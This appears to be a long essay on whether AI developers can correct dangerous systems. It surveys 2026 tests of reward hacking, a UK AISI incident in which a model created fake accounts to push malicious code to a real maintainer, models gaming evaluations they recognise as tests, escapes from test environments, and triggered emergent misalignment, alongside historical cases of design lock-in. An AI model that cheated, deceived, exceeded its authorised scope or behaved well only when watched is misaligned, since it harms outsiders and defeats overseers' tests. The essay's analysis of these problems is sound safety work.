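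He also gives a technical reason why a later correction may not help. The agents he has in mind evaluate a plan before carrying it out, using a learned estimate of reward called the value function. The actual reward comes afterwards and corrects the estimate for future plans. This works for a bad move in a game, but if the plan is to escape or to edit the reward itself, it may no longer be possible to correct the agent.

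The argument assumes that an unintended aim survives all the earlier rounds of correction. Goal misgeneralization shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. Developers may have got the aims nearly right by the time a system can outplan them. Byrnes thinks indifference to people is the default for agents that learn mainly from rewards. But he grants that when a current language model seems nice, this is some evidence that it really is, because it gets most of its habits from human writing. His case is therefore much stronger against Silver and Sutton's agents than against the models companies were selling when he wrote.

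A critic may also doubt that the system would have a long-term aim to protect. Training might produce habits and aversions that never add up to a plan for avoiding correction, or a developer might train the system to accept being switched off. But companies want agents that finish long projects despite obstacles. Such an agent would have to learn to work around every obstacle except its own developers, and that exception, like anything else it learns, could fail to carry over to new situations.

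The most doubtful assumption is that the change will be sudden. If the ability to deceive develops gradually, the first attempts should be clumsy, and developers should catch some of them. But if developers train the model against each attempt they catch, they will see fewer attempts whether the training has removed the aim of deceiving them or only made the attempts harder to detect.

Besides retraining a system, developers can confine it, monitor it, or use a second AI against it, as LeCun suggested in 2019. But in the summer of 2026, models from several companies got out of test environments meant to contain them, or used internet access in ways nobody had approved.

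The success of refinement so far doesn't settle the dispute, because both men expect it. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes even predicted that companies would soon stop the reasoning models of the time from cheating, without any new ideas.

### What tests find now

Cheating is a good test of that prediction because testers can measure it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking, or how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

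Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found that, over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The language models Gray Swan tested all went through broadly similar stages of training, yet the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Google's models alone ranged from cheating in one run out of twelve to cheating in most runs, so a buyer who knew only that a model came from Google could not predict how often it would cheat. The results support the optimists in one respect, since they show that a developer can get cheating down to a low rate and that outsiders can check. But Gray Swan had to test finished models to learn how often each one cheats.

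Testing how a model will behave is harder than testing what it can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that a test of behaviour has to establish whether a model would misbehave given the opportunity. In July 2026 the institute published a study of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

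### The July incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. They reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

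The models' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

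Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real.

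The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 in place. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their conduct, although for three of them the gap was slight or absent when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do during a long task.

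The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They had no access to training details, so their evidence for this cause is indirect. If they are right, the fault resembles the key collector's, because in both cases training rewarded a habit that does harm elsewhere.

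Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than excusing it as confusion. In an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic had found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the problem, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Readable reasoning is less useful as a safeguard if a model can wrongly convince itself that its actions are justified.

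### Why better results are hard to interpret

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---:|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
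| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mostly because it predicted that the attack would be impractical. Its more capable successors did attack, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. A developer who looked only at GPT-5.5's score could have mistaken a lack of ability for good aims.

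Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, as LeCun would predict. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The improvement may reflect better aims, or just better behavior when the models suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

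Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole drop in attacks, from 60% of runs with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, its measured rate is 60% × (1 − *s*). To reach 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts in Anthropic's own audits. At that share, the measured rate would fall only to 39%. This doesn't rule suspicion out, because the institute's scenarios may have been easier to recognise as tests than Anthropic's.

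The figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, so the problem is growing. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it said its tool results were fabricated. The institute still advises testers to count such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated, but they were real.

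### Which faults tests catch early

Tests work best on faults that are common and that the model doesn't hide. Examples are cheating on ordinary tasks and Mythos 5's attack, which the model planned in reasoning that the researchers could read. But someone still has to look for the fault. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the institute came across the July incident while measuring hacking skill.

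Rare faults are much harder to find. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but a model that attacked in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of making no attacks in 300 independent runs. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attack, and the runs would have to resemble the situations in which the fault occurs.

More test runs would not help with a system that behaves well because it recognises the test. None of the evidence from 2026 shows a model practising the kind of long-term deception Byrnes describes. Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer to finish its task, and nothing suggests that it was trying to evade its developers' corrections. But if a developer did build a system that could plan around those corrections, it would pass the tests whether or not its aims were safe.

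## How do technical fields settle on one design, and has safety ever decided it?

Even a developer who could tell a safe design from an unsafe one might have little choice between them. One design may already have cheap parts, trained engineers and twenty years of fixes, while the other is still mostly theoretical. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early and partly accidental choices determine which options remain practical later.

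Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, although engineers have usually favoured something wider. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the gauge to George Stephenson, who had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when he built railways. Later companies copied it so that their trains could run on their neighbours' lines, and a company that wanted to change had to replace its track and wheels together.

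### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. In the model in his 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently picks technology A or B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, for example because experience with it leads to better versions.

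At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Suppose that A eventually has 80 adopters and B has 59. To a person who prefers B, A is now worth 16 (8 for taste plus 8 for its adopters), and B is worth 15.9 (10 plus 5.9). That person picks A, and so does everyone afterwards, because A's lead can now only grow. The same happens whenever either technology leads by more than 20 adopters, which is the difference in taste divided by the gain per adopter (2 ÷ 0.1).

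With these numbers, it takes a little over 400 adopters on average for one technology to win, and each has an even chance. A head start of only ten adopters would raise A's chance of winning to about three in four.

Neither technology is better overall in this version. Arthur also considered a version in which everyone has the same tastes and the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone else. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those people had chosen it.

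Arthur left safety out of the model, but it is easy to add. Go back to the two groups with different tastes and suppose that B is safer, and that everyone values this at an extra 0.5. If they do so from the start, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. If they value it at more than 2, even the people who like A choose B, and B wins immediately. The required bonus grows with A's lead:

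| A's lead | Bonus needed to win over people who like B | Bonus needed to win over people who like A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | None | More than 2 |
| 20 | Any | More than 4 |
| 50 | More than 3 | More than 7 |
| 100 | More than 8 | More than 12 |

Safety can decide which design wins only if adopters value it early or very highly. But people often learn about a technology's dangers by using it, and that use also increases its lead.

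Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, objected that real people can look ahead. In the version where the worse technology wins, a company that owned the better one, B, could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price once B had improved. Puffert replies that in the important historical cases, nobody could be sure at the time which technology would turn out better. The company's strategy is also harder when B's advantage is safety, because it recovers its early losses only if later customers will pay for that advantage. Drivers will pay for brakes that protect them, but they have less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers.

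Liebowitz and Margolis also showed how easily people exaggerate the harm of being stuck with a bad standard. They cited ergonomic studies that put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY, the most famous supposed example of a bad standard, at 2 to 6% at most. Arthur's model is also limited by its assumptions that nobody can wait and that nobody owns either technology. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

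### Submarines and power stations

Nuclear power is the closest historical parallel to the worry about AGI because engineers had several designs to choose from and an accident could harm people far away.

Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow the neutrons so they split more uranium. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. But it also absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium and a fairly small core. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that neither requirement was a problem in a submarine, since the military had enriched uranium and wanted a compact engine.

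The US Navy's first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval programme, also oversaw the first large civilian nuclear power station in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It opened in 1957 with a light-water reactor that was developed from a cancelled aircraft carrier project.

Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's later dominance largely to the Navy's early adoption and heavy development of it, which gave it a head start like the ten extra adopters in Arthur's model. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost a great deal of money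 on them. Liebowitz and Margolis had this kind of below-cost selling in mind, but here it helped the design that was already ahead.

Safety played some part in the Navy's decisions, since a crew has to live beside the reactor. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, then replaced it with a light-water one. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, but Rickover complained mostly about cost, complexity and slow repairs. Nobody compared finished civilian designs and chose light water as the safest.

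Whether they would have chosen something else is disputed. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* calls the light-water reactor "not inherently safe" and argues that the industry's dependence on it kept engineers from developing a safer one, even after severe accidents. The physical argument is that radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, at first around 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. If the cooling fails, a compact core can melt within hours, as at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some gas-cooled designs contain a large mass of graphite, which absorbs heat and gives operators much more time.

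But light water has the advantage that if it boils away, the reactor loses its moderator and the chain reaction stops. The Chernobyl reactor was cooled by water but moderated by graphite, so its chain reaction could speed up as the water boiled. Another graphite reactor, cooled by air, caught fire at Windscale in England in 1957. It is also hard to judge whether a rival design would have been safer than light water, because none has been used nearly as much and people have had less chance to discover its faults.

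The case is therefore strong evidence that a field can settle on a dangerous technology's design for reasons other than public safety, but only weak evidence that the world got the less safe reactor. Engineers also kept improving the light-water reactor. After Three Mile Island they changed control rooms and operator training, and some newer ones can cool themselves for three days without pumps or operators. LeCun could fairly cite this as support for his view that people repair designs as they go.

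### The Asilomar conference

Biologists did better in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, a relative of the bacteria in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. He dropped the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. His decision is a real example of LeCun's "you just don't build it".

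In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly called for a pause in certain experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists, not governments, organised the meeting.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The lowest of four containment levels required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the highest required air locks and showers on the way out. The participants also agreed to put off some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms and copying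 genes for toxins.

Their most important safeguard was a change of design. They proposed using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and carriers for the foreign DNA that could not spread to other hosts. Berg and colleagues expected this to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and the participants agreed to make improved versions freely available. They also insisted that researchers test the weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

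Roy Curtiss, who had attended the conference, built one such strain, called χ1776. It needed nutrients that the gut doesn't supply, and bile salts killed it. Researchers then tried to make it colonise germ-free rats and mice, which have weak immune systems and no gut bacteria to compete with it. They looked for up to two months but could not recover any living bacteria from the animals. If the strain could not survive there, it was unlikely to survive in an ordinary gut.

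In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, turned the Asilomar approach into detailed guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Britain wrote its own guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a European committee of molecular biologists compared the two systems and left each country to choose, while the European Science Foundation recommended the British one. Even after the leading scientists had agreed, public bodies in several countries still had to work to bring research under safety rules.

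Asilomar is the best evidence that researchers can choose a safer design before anyone gets hurt. It is less clear how much they sacrificed, since the danger may have been small. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss himself came to think experiments with K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, were harmless, and he called for looser rules. Researchers could also keep using recombinant DNA, as long as they used a different host.

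Several conditions made the agreement easier, and few of them clearly hold for AGI:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Yes. The technique was new and its leading users knew one another. | Partly. Few companies can train the largest models, but they are in rival countries, and other designs may need less computing power. |
| A shared funder | Largely. The NIH could attach rules to its grants. | No. Competing companies raise money from private investors. |
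| A modest cost | Yes. The weakened strains were awkward to grow, but researchers could still do most of their experiments. | Unknown. Nobody has a proven safe design to price. |
| A part that people can replace | Yes. A new host left the rest of the method alone. | Partly. A developer can add a monitor, but a model's aims are not in a separate part. |
| A convincing test | Yes, for survival in the gut. | Not yet. A model may behave well because it recognises the test. |

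AI's lack of a funder like the NIH matters a great deal, because the NIH could require even biologists who had never been to Asilomar to use the safer design. Governments could impose a similar requirement on AI through regulation, but it would fall on companies that already earn money from their designs. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so nobody was asking biologists to withdraw a product.

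### Chips, transformers and money

Most AI developers now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A major reason for its success is that it suited the chips available at the time.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker named this kind of luck in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors, which do a few operations at a time, ran large networks very slowly. Graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, can do thousands of simple calculations at once. They turned out to be very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what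 a neural network does. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion adjustable connections. A year later, researchers at Stanford and the chip company Nvidia could train one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

The transformer suited these chips better than its main rival, the recurrent network, which has to process a text one word at a time, leaving much of the chip idle. In training, a transformer processes all the words of a thousand-word text together and compares each word with the others. That can mean up to a million comparisons in each round, but the chip can do them in parallel. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* reported that a transformer trained for three and a half days on eight chips translated better than earlier systems. The researchers chose the design for its quality and speed. They weren't trying to build AGI,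 so they had no reason to ask which architecture would make it safe.

Hooker's argument suggests that nobody knows whether transformers are worse than the designs they displaced, because researchers rarely put as much into testing an idea that runs badly on the chips they own as one that runs well. It doesn't show that transformers are worse, since suiting the hardware is a real merit.

Investment has since strengthened the transformer's position. The economic historian Paul David listed three conditions that keep a technology in place, and all three apply to transformers to some degree. First, the parts have to fit together, as chips, software and models do. Second, each user gains from the others, since a tool that one laboratory writes for transformers also helps other laboratories. Third, the investment is hard to reverse, as with data centres and engineers' years of experience.

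Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the Astera Institute, thinks this concentration is a mistake. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), he writes that the "overwhelming majority" of AI research is about scaling up transformers, and that this risks trapping the field in a design that small changes can't improve on. He isn't neutral, since Astera is committing more than $1 billion over ten years to brain-inspired AI. But that funding is also evidence against complete lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a wealthy sponsor to fund an alternative that looked promising enough.

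AI developers may also find it easier to switch designs than railways did, because a new learning algorithm could probably use many of the same chips, software tools and engineers, while a wider train can't use a narrow track. Byrnes warns that if somebody found an algorithm that worked better than language models, companies could quickly use everything they had built for language models to improve it. This would also help a safer design catch up, but only if the design worked better too or somebody insisted on it.

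### Training on human feedback

Safety research did shape one part of the standard design, the stage in which a language model learns from people's ratings. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Several of them worked on AI safety, and they wanted to address the problem that people often can't write down a reward that captures what they want, which Russell and LeCun later argued about.

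Their method avoids having to write one. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The agent then trains to earn a high score from the reward model, while the person keeps comparing new clips. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

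OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For a model of GPT-3's full size, this extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, later that year, and other companies soon adopted the method.

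This is the optimists' best example from within AI. Researchers who worried about unintended aims invented a technique, and within a few years it was standard in the industry. But its adopters, in Arthur's terms, did not need to value safety, because they valued the technique for making better products. We therefore can't infer from its success what companies would do with a method that made models safer but no more useful. Companies also did not reject a design when they adopted it, since they added the new stage to transformers they had already pretrained.

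The motives were also mixed from the beginning. The 2017 paper presented human feedback as a practical way to teach agents complicated tasks, and other researchers had already trained agents on people's ratings. The method also rewards what raters like, which is not always good for them, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update.

Some people who worry about AI think the technique did harm by making language models profitable sooner, which drew in more money and more competitors. In 2023 Christiano defended his decision to work on it, arguing that its effect on the pace of AI had been fairly small and that researchers needed to try simple alignment methods before they could study harder ones. If the critics are right, a safety technique can help lock in the design it was meant to make safer.

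### Inventing the motives first

Developers could instead try to settle the safety question before one design becomes standard. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses a military example to show why the order of inventions matters. A working missile shield would have very different effects depending on whether it came before or after many countries had deployed long-range missiles.

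Byrnes made a proposal of this kind to Dileep George, an AI researcher who studies the brain and was then at Google DeepMind. Both expect AGI to come from something other than language models, probably an algorithm like the one the human cortex uses to learn about the world. George was trying to figure out that algorithm, and Byrnes asked him to put that work aside and first figure out how to give such a system docile or kind motives.

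Byrnes thinks the cortex learns what the world is like, while innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Someone could therefore understand the cortex completely and still not know how to make an AGI care about people. He doesn't expect good motives to appear by themselves as a system becomes more capable, and he cites highly competent sociopaths as evidence that they need not.

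Byrnes also doubts there will be time to do the work afterwards. New algorithms attract little attention until they outperform existing ones, so the public may notice this one only when most of the research is finished. He thinks that would leave perhaps a couple of years, and possibly no time at all, before such systems could escape human control for good. George had suggested that AGI would develop gradually and that people would adapt to problems as they arose. Byrnes answers that even gradual development could be too fast for people to adapt.

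One objection is that nobody can design motives for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Engineers learn about brakes by testing them on cars, and evidence from current models suggests that developers discover most faults by running the finished system. Byrnes replies that researchers can start now because they already know enough about how the brain learns, and that the remaining details of the cortex would hardly help. He may be right that they can start, but a theory of motives that nobody had tested on a working system would be a weak reason to trust that system. At some point, researchers would have to stop putting theory first and start building and testing.

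The two problems may also be impossible to separate. Byrnes himself argues that an AGI needs motives such as curiosity to become competent, because people get good at mathematics partly by wanting to think about it. Research on how to instil motives could then bring AGI closer, much as human feedback made language models more useful. He would presumably answer that researchers could concentrate on kindness, which, unlike curiosity, isn't needed for competence. But a method for instilling kindness might also work for curiosity.

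Even if George had agreed, somebody else could have finished the algorithm, and Byrnes stresses in other contexts how hard it is to get everyone in the world to agree to anything. Byrnes's request still makes sense if few people are close to the answer, since each one who changes course gives the field some more time and adds to the work on motives. It makes much less sense if language models reach AGI first. One critic of the proposal said nobody could yet know whether they would. Byrnes was writing only about the case in which they don't, which he thinks is likely enough to prepare for.

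George has continued his work, and in February 2026 he left Google DeepMind to lead Astera's AGI research, which according to McCaleb aims at "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". Astera's *Neuro & AGI* lists AI safety as one of three complementary efforts, beside neuroscience and AI based on it. So Astera plans to pursue safety alongside the learning algorithm, whereas Byrnes wanted safety to come first. McCaleb also promises open science and opposes "locking insights away". At Asilomar, biologists agreed to share their safer bacteria with everyone. But if Astera's researchers work out the learning algorithm before they know how to give it good motives, their commitment to openness would be a reason to share the algorithm first.

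## Are language models safe because they imitate people, and does that last?

Google's researchers chose the transformer because it translated well, and companies took up human feedback because it made better products. If the resulting language models are fairly safe, something other than selection for safety must explain it. Nesov's explanation was that they imitate people. On this view, safety was a side effect of the easiest known way to give a machine human abilities, and developers could lose it as they add other kinds of training.

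### How text becomes behaviour

Suppose the pretraining data contain the line "I'm sorry, I broke your cup. I'll buy you another." Training makes the second sentence more probable after the first. A language model writes by choosing words according to these probabilities, so when it learns that people who break cups offer to replace them, it also becomes more likely to offer, even if it has no wish to be polite.

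Byrnes discusses this at length in *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay on why he expects later kinds of AI to be much more dangerous than language models. He thinks nothing in the human brain works this way. A person who sees a stranger queuing for ice cream learns where to get some, but joins the queue only if she wants ice cream. People do imitate one another, but because they want to, and they copy people they admire more readily than people they despise.

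A decent system and one waiting for a chance to do harm would both answer politely, so a polite answer can't by itself distinguish them. A language model's politeness is still more likely to be sincere, because the model learns from human writing, where people who seem considerate mostly are. An agent that learns only from rewards has no such starting point, so Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that its good manners would be almost no evidence of decency.

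He guesses that imitation accounts for 99% of what current language models can do. He gives the example of a hard mathematical proof, using figures that he admits are partly made up. An untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the correct proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. The probability grows by about 49.5 factors of ten in total, and 47 of those come from pretraining. That is 95% rather than 99%, but it still supports his point that later training mostly makes the model more likely to do things it could already do after pretraining.

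The same figures also show why a small share can matter a lot. A mathematician has no use for a model that proves the theorem once in a thousand attempts, but would find one that succeeds three times in ten very useful. If later training can change a model's usefulness this much by picking among the habits it already has, it might also change the model's character.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on imitation. Byrnes notes that much of the training text is fiction or raw data, and that models sometimes generalise in ways no person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. People are also not safe in every situation. A perfect copy of an ordinary person, running as a million fast instances with control over important computers, would have more power than any ordinary person has ever had, and human writing offers little evidence about how it would behave.

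Nesov's claim that language models are plausibly safe *only* because they imitate people is therefore hard to establish. Human feedback also contributes to their safety, and so does incompetence. In the British institute's simulations, GPT-5.5 never attacked an outsider, mostly because it predicted the attack would fail.

### Capable without being ruthless

Optimists also see language models as evidence against much of the older writing on AI risk, which pictured a capable AI as a relentless optimiser, a far cleverer version of Russell's coffee robot. Language models can now do work that very few people can do, and they mostly seem helpful rather than ruthless.

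OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra's conduct drew about half as many serious flags as Sol's.

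A more capable model can behave better than its predecessor. But in the British institute's scenarios, Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol did, though it usually called its tool results fake. The two sets of results refute the idea that greater capability always makes a model more ruthless, but they give little reason for confidence that Astra behaves well in situations nobody has tested.

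Byrnes agrees with the many researchers who find it absurd to think that a model such as Claude is secretly a scheming sociopath. But he thinks this is little evidence about a system that gets its abilities other than by copying people.

The optimists' best answer is that AGI will probably come from language models anyway, because developers have strong commercial reasons to keep pretraining. Even a model's bad behaviour would then come from human text and resemble that of human villains, which people are good at recognising. It is less clear that this would hold for a system well beyond human ability. The villainous personas researchers have found in models so far are crude, but training that selects for skill could produce a skilful one. Whether AGI keeps the benefits of imitation therefore depends largely on what developers do to the model after pretraining.

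### What later training selects

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three groups: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that is nice until a chance for betrayal comes up, and everything else, such as rude or incoherent answers. He gives no numbers, but suppose for illustration that the groups make up 60%, 2% and 38% of the model's behaviour.

Human feedback removes most of the rude and incoherent behaviour. It can't separate nice behaviour that stays nice from treacherous behaviour, because the two look identical to the person rating the answers. If all 38 points of rude and incoherent behaviour disappear, the behaviour that stays nice makes up 97% of what remains and the treacherous behaviour 3%, which is the same 30 to 1 ratio as in the text.

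Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is different, because it rewards whatever succeeds. If lying or cheating sometimes helps, training will favour behaviour that includes it. If this makes the treacherous group five times as common relative to the decent one, the ratio of decent to treacherous falls to 6 to 1, and the treacherous group produces one act in seven. Byrnes compares this to an exchange rate, with developers giving up some trustworthiness to gain competence. He thinks better training tasks can reduce the loss of trustworthiness, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

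He supported this with reports that the reasoning models of the time lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Gray Swan's cheating rates varied widely, and even the models that cheated least had been through a lot of reinforcement learning. This suggests that how much such training increases cheating depends heavily on the developer.

Developers seldom publish how they divide their computing budgets, so it is hard to find out how much reinforcement learning they now use. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that training its V3.2 model after pretraining used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. According to xAI's figures from July 2025, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used roughly as much computing as pretraining. Both are far more than training on human feedback took for a model the size of GPT-3. Byrnes warns that the amount of computing overstates the effect of reinforcement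 learning, because most of it goes into generating attempts at a problem and relatively little into changing the model. But he also thinks people should worry more about deception if reinforcement learning grows enough to supply abilities that pretraining did not.

### Insecure code

A model's inherited character can change with much less training than that. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by further training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics, AI or people.

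The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Examples included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that could injure the person asking. On a broader set of questions, the model's rate was about 6%. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to general conduct *emergent misalignment*.

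In the comparison groups, a model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did a model trained on the flawed code when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't have caused the change, and it mattered whether the assistant had a decent reason for writing them.

Surprisingly, this supports the idea that models behave like people because they learned from people. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is likely to be unpleasant in other ways, whereas a teacher who demonstrates a flaw is not. The model had learned both characters in pretraining, and 6,000 examples were enough to bring out the saboteur. The experiment therefore also shows that a small amount of further training can change which kind of person a model behaves like.

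Developers also have a reason to doubt their tests, because in another version the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later studied why some questions bring out much more misconduct than others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the damage depends partly on what the model had already learned. They also tried different training schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow task without the wider harm, but found no strong case in which it learned the task equally well and was better aligned.

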